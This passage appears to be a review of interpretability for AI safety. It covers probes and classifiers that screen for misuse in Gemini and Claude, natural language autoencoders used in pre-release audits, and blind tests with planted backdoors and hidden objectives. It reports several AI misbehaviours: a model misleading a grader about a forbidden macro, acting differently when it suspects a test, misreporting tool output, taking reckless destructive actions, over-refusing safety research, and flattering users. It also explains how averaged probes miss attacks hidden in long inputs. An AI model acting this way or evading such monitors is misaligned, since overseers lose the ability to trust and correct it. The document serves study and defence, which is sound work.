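Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they all concern one kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept first and then acts on it. An SAE is at a disadvantage there, because its features can't contain more information than the activations it compresses. In other tasks the researcher is trying to find the concept, and an SAE supplies candidates that nobody had to think of in advance.

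Their main example is a study of which news headlines attract readers. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. Movva, who co-led the reply, also led that study. In another example, Anthropic researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active in a model before it wrote a line of verse ending in that word, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes.

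Errors also matter less in discovery than in monitoring. If a feature misses some headlines about protests, researchers can label the headlines directly and check whether protests predict engagement. A monitor has no second step, so every text its feature misses gets through.

The distinction fits most of the evidence, including the question marks in DeepMind's data and the faults that Goodfire found in preference data. It is less clear that SAEs are the best tool even for discovery, given how well ordinary probes did in hindsight. The main point about monitoring stands even if the reply is right, because a company that screens for cyberattacks already knows what it is looking for.

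### The probes in Gemini

Four of the eight researchers on the DeepMind test later helped develop probes for Gemini, Google's main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how they detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products. Such requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble those from people who defend computer systems.

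The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average, so it can miss a short harmful request in a long input. Suppose harmful tokens score 4, harmless ones score −1, and the alarm goes off when the average is above 0. A request of 100 harmful tokens averages 4. If the user pastes it into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average drops to −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. In one set of tests, a probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

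Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, since the harmful request scores 4 however much code surrounds it. The researchers' first design of this type, MultiMax, uses several scoring directions v, takes the highest score for each and adds them up:

score = Σ_v max_j (v · y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has transformed it. MultiMax missed 0.4% of the long attacks but raised too many false alarms. If one in a million harmless tokens scores above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm.

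The design that the team selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

score = max_t ( Σ_j a_j v_j / Σ_j a_j ), where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

Here v_j is the score of token j, and a_j is a learned weight for how much that token matters. One odd token is now less likely to trigger the monitor, but a short harmful passage still can.

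The table compares these designs with Gemini models that Google prompted to do the same job. Attention probes take a weighted average over the whole prompt. The last column combines all the tests and weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Gradual attacks over several messages missed | Weighted error |
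| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
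| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The selected probe comes close to the two larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and beats the smallest. But the weighted error makes the probe look better at catching attacks than it is, since it missed about a quarter of the gradual attacks, twice as many as Flash. The new design mainly saves training cost, since training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive.

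The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at designs based on the highest score without being told about them, and the best had a weighted error of 2.53%. As with some of the architecture changes, trial and error led to solutions similar to those from human diagnosis.

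### Deferring to a language model

The probe can leave uncertain cases to a language model. In this cascade, prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, prompts above an upper threshold count as attacks, and the language model judges those in between. When the selected probe deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash in about 8% of cases, the weighted error was lower than with either one alone. This works because the probe and the language model tend to make different mistakes.

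Kramár and colleagues report that such a cascade can be more accurate than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. Deferring 8% of cases would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash if all prompts were equally long, so either the deferred prompts are much shorter than average or the two figures come from different thresholds. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than for greater accuracy.

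Determined attackers can still get past all of these classifiers, including the language models.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic arrived at a similar design. Its first Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, added 23.7% to computing costs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested probes as a cheaper option. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest language model tested. A probe that used the highest value of a running average performed as well as a separate classifier about 2% of the size of the monitored model. On Google's tests, a probe of this second kind missed under 2% of long attacks but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts.

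The 2026 system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also has to classify answers while the model is writing them. Its training labels apply to whole conversations, and harmful conversations often begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for rating a harmless opening as safe. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and use a softmax over these averages to weight the training error at each position, so that positions with higher averages count more.

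If the opening of a conversation scores −2 and a later passage scores 3, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the later passage 99.3%, so the probe can rate the opening as safe with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, so training strongly discourages it.

In the finished system, a linear probe screens everything and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The final score combines the two:

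z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

For a month starting in December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic. The table compares the system with three others that do not use probes. A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
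| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Between the last two rows, adding the probe cut the computing cost by a factor of eight, on top of the savings from using two stages and newer models. The improvement in security is much less certain. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, and five in 569,000 on the one without. If both systems were equally secure, a result at least this good for the probe would occur about half the time. Refusals rose slightly with the probe.

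Better evidence on security comes from about 7,000 recorded attack conversations. The probe alone did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did clearly better than either. The probe's judgements also differed more from the Haiku classifier's than two language-model classifiers' judgements differed from each other. But the researchers used the same conversations to choose the weights for combining the scores and to test the combination, and none of these attacks had targeted the probe.

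Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 and highlights an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. That drop is measured against the 0.38% published for the original system. Compared with the previous-generation system in the table, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, the drop is about a third.

### Later deployments, and a rival without probes

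The use of probes has since spread. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag possible misuse in real time, amid concern that its models could find unknown security flaws. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system that monitors the company's own AI agents for unauthorised behaviour. Activation probes are its first layer, followed by a language model that reviews the agents' work, further automated investigation and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes for detecting when agents cheat on a task to get a high score.

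In the same month as OpenAI's description, Anthropic published a monitor that needs no probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) follow each of Claude's answers with a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude replies with a few tokens that give the type of harm and a priority for human review. Like a probe, this takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results.

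On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, including 94% of the high-priority ones, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations. These figures are not comparable with those for probes, because they measure agreement with another classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It runs only after an answer is complete, whereas a probe can stop an answer partway through. For reviewing conversations afterwards, though, self-assessment is now the baseline that a probe should have to beat.

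### Is a trained classifier an interpretability finding?

A sceptic can say that these monitors owe little to interpretability. Engineers train a probe on labelled examples like any other classifier, and nobody has to understand how the model represents harm. The Gemini probes put a small neural network between the activations and the score, which makes them harder to interpret than a single direction. Improving them mostly meant finding better ways to combine scores across tokens, a problem that also arises in ordinary text classification.

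The case for giving interpretability some credit rests on the history of probes, which began as a research tool for finding out what information a network's layers contain. That a simple linear probe can detect something as complex as harmful intent from a model's activations is a finding about the model, and it was not obvious. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well their linear probe worked, and wrote in March 2025 that such probes could already monitor leading models with little compute. Ten months later, some of the same people reported using probes this way for Gemini. The finding was actionable by the standard of Orgad and colleagues, since it informed a decision about a product.

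This credit goes to one of the field's oldest and simplest tools. The evidence from monitoring does not support SAEs, and it does not show that developers need to understand a model's mechanisms in detail to make it safer.

All of these monitors also leave the model itself unchanged. Anthropic's 2025 study describes this as an advantage, because training the main model to classify requests could harm its other abilities and make the safeguards harder to update. Researchers can retrain a separate probe whenever they find a new kind of attack. But if the probe misses a request, the only remaining protection is the model's own safety training.

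## What developers report from audits before release

Developers of leading AI models test each new model before release and publish the results in a system card, a report on the model's abilities, faults and safeguards. An audit before release can lead the developer to correct the training data, train the model further or withhold it, whereas a monitor can only catch a fault while people are using the model. Anthropic appears to have published the most about using models' internals in such audits. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes investigations with sparse autoencoders, steering vectors and a new tool that turns activations into English text.

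### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, whereas with a sparse autoencoder someone has to work out what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presented the method in May, after Anthropic had used it on Opus 4.6. The system card, published in February, calls the tool an "activation oracle". A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study.

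1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of it, a few short paragraphs long.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only this description and computes an activation ĥ from it.

Training minimises the reconstruction error, averaged over many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the first term of the loss for a sparse autoencoder, but with a piece of text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of descriptions and activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained:

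score = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, and a score of 0 means that ĥ is no better than always guessing it.

This objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore fine-tune both halves of the autoencoder before starting reinforcement learning. They train them on Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would represent internally at the end of each of many short texts. Fine-tuning alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a hidden code rather than in their meaning, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly.

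The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the intervention worked only about half the time.

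A second experiment is more convincing because the edited words did not appear in the desired answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a steering vector that increased the share of odd answers more effectively than a random vector did. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

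The method takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so reading every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors use it to investigate transcripts that already look odd.

### From English prompts to Russian answers

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, such as Russian, Arabic or Spanish. In one case, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at night while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian.

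The model's internals pointed to Russian before the word "vodka", an obvious clue in the message. At "sitting", a few words earlier, the autoencoder described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian. An SAE feature for Russia became active even earlier, at "next". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, and in all five the descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model wrote in it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

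The model settled on a language before it had any reasonable clue, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, the model would learn to guess a user's native language from faint traces and answer in it. They later found training examples that matched this description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues diagnose the fault but do not report that anyone corrected the data, and they do not give rates of switching before and after a repair. Anthropic attributes the fault to "earlier versions" of Opus 4.6, which suggests that it had disappeared or become rare by release, but its case study does not mention the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for the public, presents the case as an example of improving Claude's safety and reliability.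 That is plausible, since a company that finds broken training data has good reason to fix it, but neither account documents a fix or a resulting improvement in the model.

A simpler method might also have found the data. The model was answering in a different language from the prompt, so an engineer could have run a language detector over the fine-tuning examples and listed the mismatches. Some would have been harmless, such as translation requests, but a person reading the rest would probably have noticed the pattern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not compare their tool with such a search. They argue that it is hard to think of a question that would have led a question-answering tool to the same observation. This is a good argument for a tool that works without questions, but searching the data doesn't require asking about the model's internals either.

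### A wrong label and a rigged tool

Another fault came from wrong labels in the training data. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated one answer and then repeatedly wrote another. In one geometry problem, it correctly calculated an area of 24 but wrote 48, noted the error, and wrote 48 again. Training had rewarded 48 because the problem was labelled with that answer.

Anthropic investigated with an attribution graph, which estimates how features influence one another and the output. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the problem. The autoencoder's description at one word of the problem gave 48 as the standard answer. This is good evidence that the model had memorised the label. But the researchers suspected wrong labels before they used the autoencoder, and solving the problem independently would have exposed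 this one. Anthropic does not describe a correction in this case either, and says it does not expect the behaviour to occur appreciably often outside training.

Internal evidence contributed more to the investigation of how Opus 4.6 reported results from a rigged calculator. Automated behavioural tests had shown that the model sometimes misreported what a tool returned. In one test, the calculator returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model told the user that the calculator had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model was lying deliberately.

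The attribution graph supported a more innocent explanation. The model had already calculated 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. The features for deception became active only after the model had given the false report. Anthropic concluded that the substitution was unintentional, although the model seemed to register the discrepancy afterwards. Behavioural tests alone would have revealed the misreporting but left its cause much less certain. The finding made the fault look less dangerous, but Anthropic does not attribute any change in the model to it.

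### Invented details

The autoencoder's descriptions contain many false statements. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors did not become less common during training, even as reconstruction improved. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim that recurred at several tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers advise users to look for recurring themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

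A robustness test later in 2026 showed that the reconstruction score is weak evidence of accuracy. Other researchers used Anthropic's published code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One autoencoder started from Claude's ordinary guesses, and another from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. A Claude model then checked the claims in the resulting descriptions against the original texts.

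| Descriptions used for the warm start | Final score | True claims after warm start | True claims after full training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one was about ten times as likely as the other to make a true claim. Training also made the ordinary version's claims less likely to be true than they had been after the warm start. Reconstruction may depend mostly on a small part of the description. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each guess still scored 0.67.

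Training removed irrelevant additions. When the researchers ended every guess with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

Larger models may do better than Qwen. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own checks found that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details. All these checks tested claims about the text, which anyone can verify more directly than claims about a model's suspicions or intentions. The researchers confirmed the diagnosis of language switching without relying on the descriptions, by finding the malformed examples, but a claim that a model secretly suspects a test has no such confirmation.

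### Suppressing evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested. This evaluation awareness is the strongest reason to look inside a model before release. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for developers, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because of it. According to Anthropic, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could conclude much from the results either way.

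Anthropic had already encountered evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Its researchers compared SAE features from different stages of training and found that this awareness had increased dramatically on alignment tests. When they suppressed the relevant directions in the activations, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

The researchers repeated the experiment on Opus 4.6 with four steering vectors. They built each one from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the conversation as a test and one describing it as an ordinary exchange with a user. They subtracted a vector at every layer, with a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation size in the middle of the model. Stronger steering began to produce broken text. As a control, they used vectors built from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it.

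| Test | Result with evaluation awareness suppressed |
| --- | --- |
| Automated audits, vector for test versus conversation | Moderate increase in misaligned behaviour |
| Automated audits, three other vectors | Much smaller effects |
| Blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime | Misbehaviour stayed near zero |
| Sycophancy, and deceiving users on instruction | Stayed near zero |
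| Practical biology questions | No significant change in accuracy |

Anthropic plots the sizes of these effects in charts and describes them mostly in words. When steered with the most effective vector, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The increase came mainly from Opus 4.6 helping users with misuse and following harmful system prompts.

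Anthropic mentions two possible explanations for this result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more readily in real conversations, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing that thought would weaken a safeguard that also works in real use. The experiment is somewhat reassuring about blackmail and sabotage, because removing much of the model's stated suspicion did not make it misbehave. This reassurance is incomplete because, in the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated the model's remarks about being tested, but the autoencoder still found signs of unstated awareness at a fairly high rate.

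### How often does a model suspect a test without saying so?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure unstated awareness of being tested more systematically. They took 50 random tokens from each answer by Opus 4.6, generated a description of the activation at each token, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions clearly referred to a test. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

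By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being evaluated in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during programming, though it did not mention its suspicion in them. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The measure exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

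These percentages can be high even when very few descriptions mention a test. If each transcript had 50 independent descriptions and only 0.6% of all descriptions mentioned a test, 26% of transcripts would contain at least one mention (1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. As expected, it rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried.

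The blackmail test shows how much the absolute numbers depend on the procedure. In February, Anthropic sampled 50 tokens per transcript and reported very high rates of unstated awareness of being tested. In May, the same 50-token rule with a new grader flagged a smaller share of transcripts than the share in which the model openly said it suspected a test, so it must have missed some of those transcripts.

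The obvious baseline is to ask the model afterwards whether it thought the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and that a deceptive model might lie. Both objections are reasonable, but the researchers do not report how their method compares with this baseline. They also acknowledge that a linear probe might detect the same thing with far less compute.

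Another kind of test directly measures how a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task belongs to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, chosen because it seemed especially telling, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Still, adding one sentence gave a clear measure of the effect without access to the model's activations, though it could not show how often the model believes it is being tested without being told.

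### Monitoring during training

Auditors can also look for warning signs in training transcripts. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tracked SAE features related to evaluation awareness and found that one group activated for genuine rather than spurious reasons in about one in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. These included an implausibly intense conversation, a task that required a database nobody had filled, and a request to prove a false theorem.

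An empty database and an impossible proof are defects in the training tasks, so the features helped find tasks worth repairing. Anthropic does not report whether it repaired them. In most of these cases the model also stated its suspicion in its written reasoning, so searching that reasoning would probably have found many of the same defects.

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, was told not to use macros, which are small programs that automate steps in other software. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internals at this point referred to a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it, although the model never mentioned a grader in anything it wrote.

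A reviewer who compared the script with the instructions would have found both the macro and the false statement. The autoencoder added evidence about the motive, which can help a developer decide whether a fault is a careless error or an attempt to deceive. No one can check the motive directly, so the tool's invented details matter most for claims of this kind.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview includes monitoring of training data and environments in its evidence about risk. Findings from this monitoring can therefore inform the company's overall judgement even if they do not lead to a specific fix.

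### Have internals decided a release?

Anthropic's reasons for its most important decisions in 2026 were mainly its models' capabilities and past behaviour. It kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's capabilities. Later in the year, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

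These cards include evidence from models' internals as a supplement. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its internals indicated that it was aware the actions were transgressive. This is worrying because it suggests that teaching the model which actions are out of bounds would not be enough to prevent them. Anthropic released the model, with extra safeguards in the version for general use.

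By November, Anthropic was regularly scoring internal evidence of evaluation awareness. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how strongly the model's internals connect awareness of a test to something the model does. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

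In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that readers cannot tell from these figures how to adjust their confidence in the model. A high score shows that awareness of a test affected a choice, but not whether it made the choice better or worse, or by how much. According to cheema, the system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of either. The steering experiments on Opus 4.6 addressed this question, so Anthropic has a method for answering it.

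A release decision would be hard to trace to any one piece of evidence, even with more disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by overall impression whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Evidence from the model's internals may influence that impression without appearing among the stated reasons. But Anthropic is not publicly known to have delayed, retrained or withheld a model mainly because of what it found in the activations.

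The same is true of OpenAI and Google. In its research on persona features, OpenAI explained a fault that its researchers had deliberately created by fine-tuning on bad data. OpenAI also uses activation probes on its own agents, and Google uses them in Gemini, to monitor models already in use.

### Faults that developers found through behaviour

Developers often give a more complete record of faults they found by observing behaviour. For example, the system card that describes the language switching also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told Anthropic that two earlier Claude models refused some requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic reproduced the refusals, built a test from similar requests and set out to reduce the refusals in Opus 4.6. The refusal rate fell from around 60% in the earlier models to 14%. The card's account of this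 work does not involve the models' internals.

OpenAI's best-known case began in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them extravagantly, including praise for plainly bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It said that a combination of training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

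Some of OpenAI's testers felt before release that the model's manner was slightly off, but the standard tests and a user trial looked good, and the company had no specific test for flattery. A probe for sycophancy might have given the testers a number to support their impression, but so might a set of prompts that invite flattery. OpenAI chose to add tests of the second kind to its release process.

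In 2026, OpenAI explained why its models had begun to mention goblins and similar creatures in unrelated answers. Researchers counted these mentions in ChatGPT's answers and found that most came from a "nerdy" personality setting, although it accounted for only a small share of use. They compared training answers with and without such words and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality favoured answers that mentioned the creatures. The mentions had spread to other settings, partly because later training reused the model's own answers. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data.

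Both this investigation and the one into language switching began with a strange habit, which researchers traced to a fault in training. OpenAI could use a program to count the word "goblin", but searching text works less well for a habit without a characteristic vocabulary, such as praise for confused physics, which Goodfire's researchers found with SAE features.

The clearest public example of alignment tests stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September 2026 after planning to release it in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Here too, the public reasons concern the model's behaviour, though OpenAI may also have examined its activations.

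## Blind tests with deliberately planted faults

Nobody can check whether Claude Mythos Preview really meant to mislead a grader, because an audit before release has no known correct answer. In a blind test, one team trains a hidden fault into a model, and other people or AI agents try to find it, with or without access to the model's internals. Researchers call the altered model a *model organism* and the exercise an auditing game. Because the first team knows the fault, it can mark the auditors' answers right or wrong. It can also measure how much a tool helps by giving it to only some auditors and comparing their success with that of the others. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted faults also helps with faults that arise on their own.

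### Backdoors in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 image classifier by altering a small share of its training pictures, about one in 3,000 for most triggers. Four backdoors responded to a small patch pasted into the picture, four to a visual style and four to an everyday object. For example, a smiley patch made the network classify a picture as "bullfrog", and a fork made it choose "cicada". Ordinary test pictures rarely contain such triggers, and accuracy on them fell by only 2.9 points.

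The researchers tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which build an image from scratch and adjust it until the network gives a chosen answer. If forks make the network answer "cicada", an image optimised for "cicada" may look like a fork. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten images per backdoor and picked the trigger from eight options.

*Challenges and Prizes*, MIT CSAIL's rules page for a later competition, reports that people using the best single tool chose correctly 49% of the time, or for about six of the 12 backdoors. Guessing would give one or two. People did slightly better when they saw the images from all nine tools together, but the difference was within the margin of error. Images of inner neurons linked to the wrong answer helped less than images of the output neuron itself, and no tool revealed the style triggers.

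Casper and colleagues also tested 16 heatmap tools on pictures that already contained the trigger, which a real auditor would not have. Most of the tools still struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector.

The tools would do worse than 49% in practice. A real auditor has no list of eight options and does not know which of the network's 1,000 categories to investigate. Backdoors also tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be easier to find than natural faults.

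The competition offered $4,000 for beating the previous record of 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun's team set a new record with a refined version of one of the best earlier tools. A second challenge asked entrants to name four secret trigger objects without options to choose from. Yun's team and another entrant, Nicolson, named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two other entries named three, and one named a single trigger. Both perfect entries compared the altered network with a clean one. The style triggers remained hard to find.

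### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an auditing game on a variant of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from higher scores for recipes with chocolate to lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to hide that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover the objective behind this behaviour, which was to exploit the known errors of reward models.

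*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams succeeded. Interpretability tools helped auditors in these early experiments, but Anthropic later explained that they did so by helping to trace the behaviour to the training data. The clearest evidence is another 2025 experiment, in which Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for text that revealed the behaviour.

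### The rerun with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 to find out whether an auditor could read the motive from the model's activations instead. Using only generic text, they trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. The auditor was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. It could always chat with the target model, and the researchers varied its other tools.

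| Access to training data | Result |
| --- | --- |
| None, without the natural language autoencoder | Found the motive in under 3% of runs, even with other internal tools |
| None, with the natural language autoencoder | Found the motive in 12–15% of runs |
| First-stage text only, including the invented documents | Search alone did well, and the autoencoder added nothing |
| All stages | Less successful than with first-stage text only; the autoencoder helped, the SAE did not |

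The auditor did worse with more data because it expected the fault to come from the later stages of training and mostly searched there. When it had only the first-stage text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. A simple text search was therefore a very strong baseline when the auditor searched the right data.

The autoencoder's advantage without training data is evidence that activations can reveal a motive. Even a success rate of 12–15% is useful if an auditor can repeat the investigation. At 13% per run, ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of at least one success, although someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

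Two design choices favoured the autoencoder. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer described individual biases but did not mention reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the earlier grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such reports, but a test by people who had not developed the tool would be more convincing. The autoencoder also did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviours themselves.

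### Internal tools against plain questioning

AuditBench has 56 target models, whereas the hidden-objective game has one. All 56 are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and they cover 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

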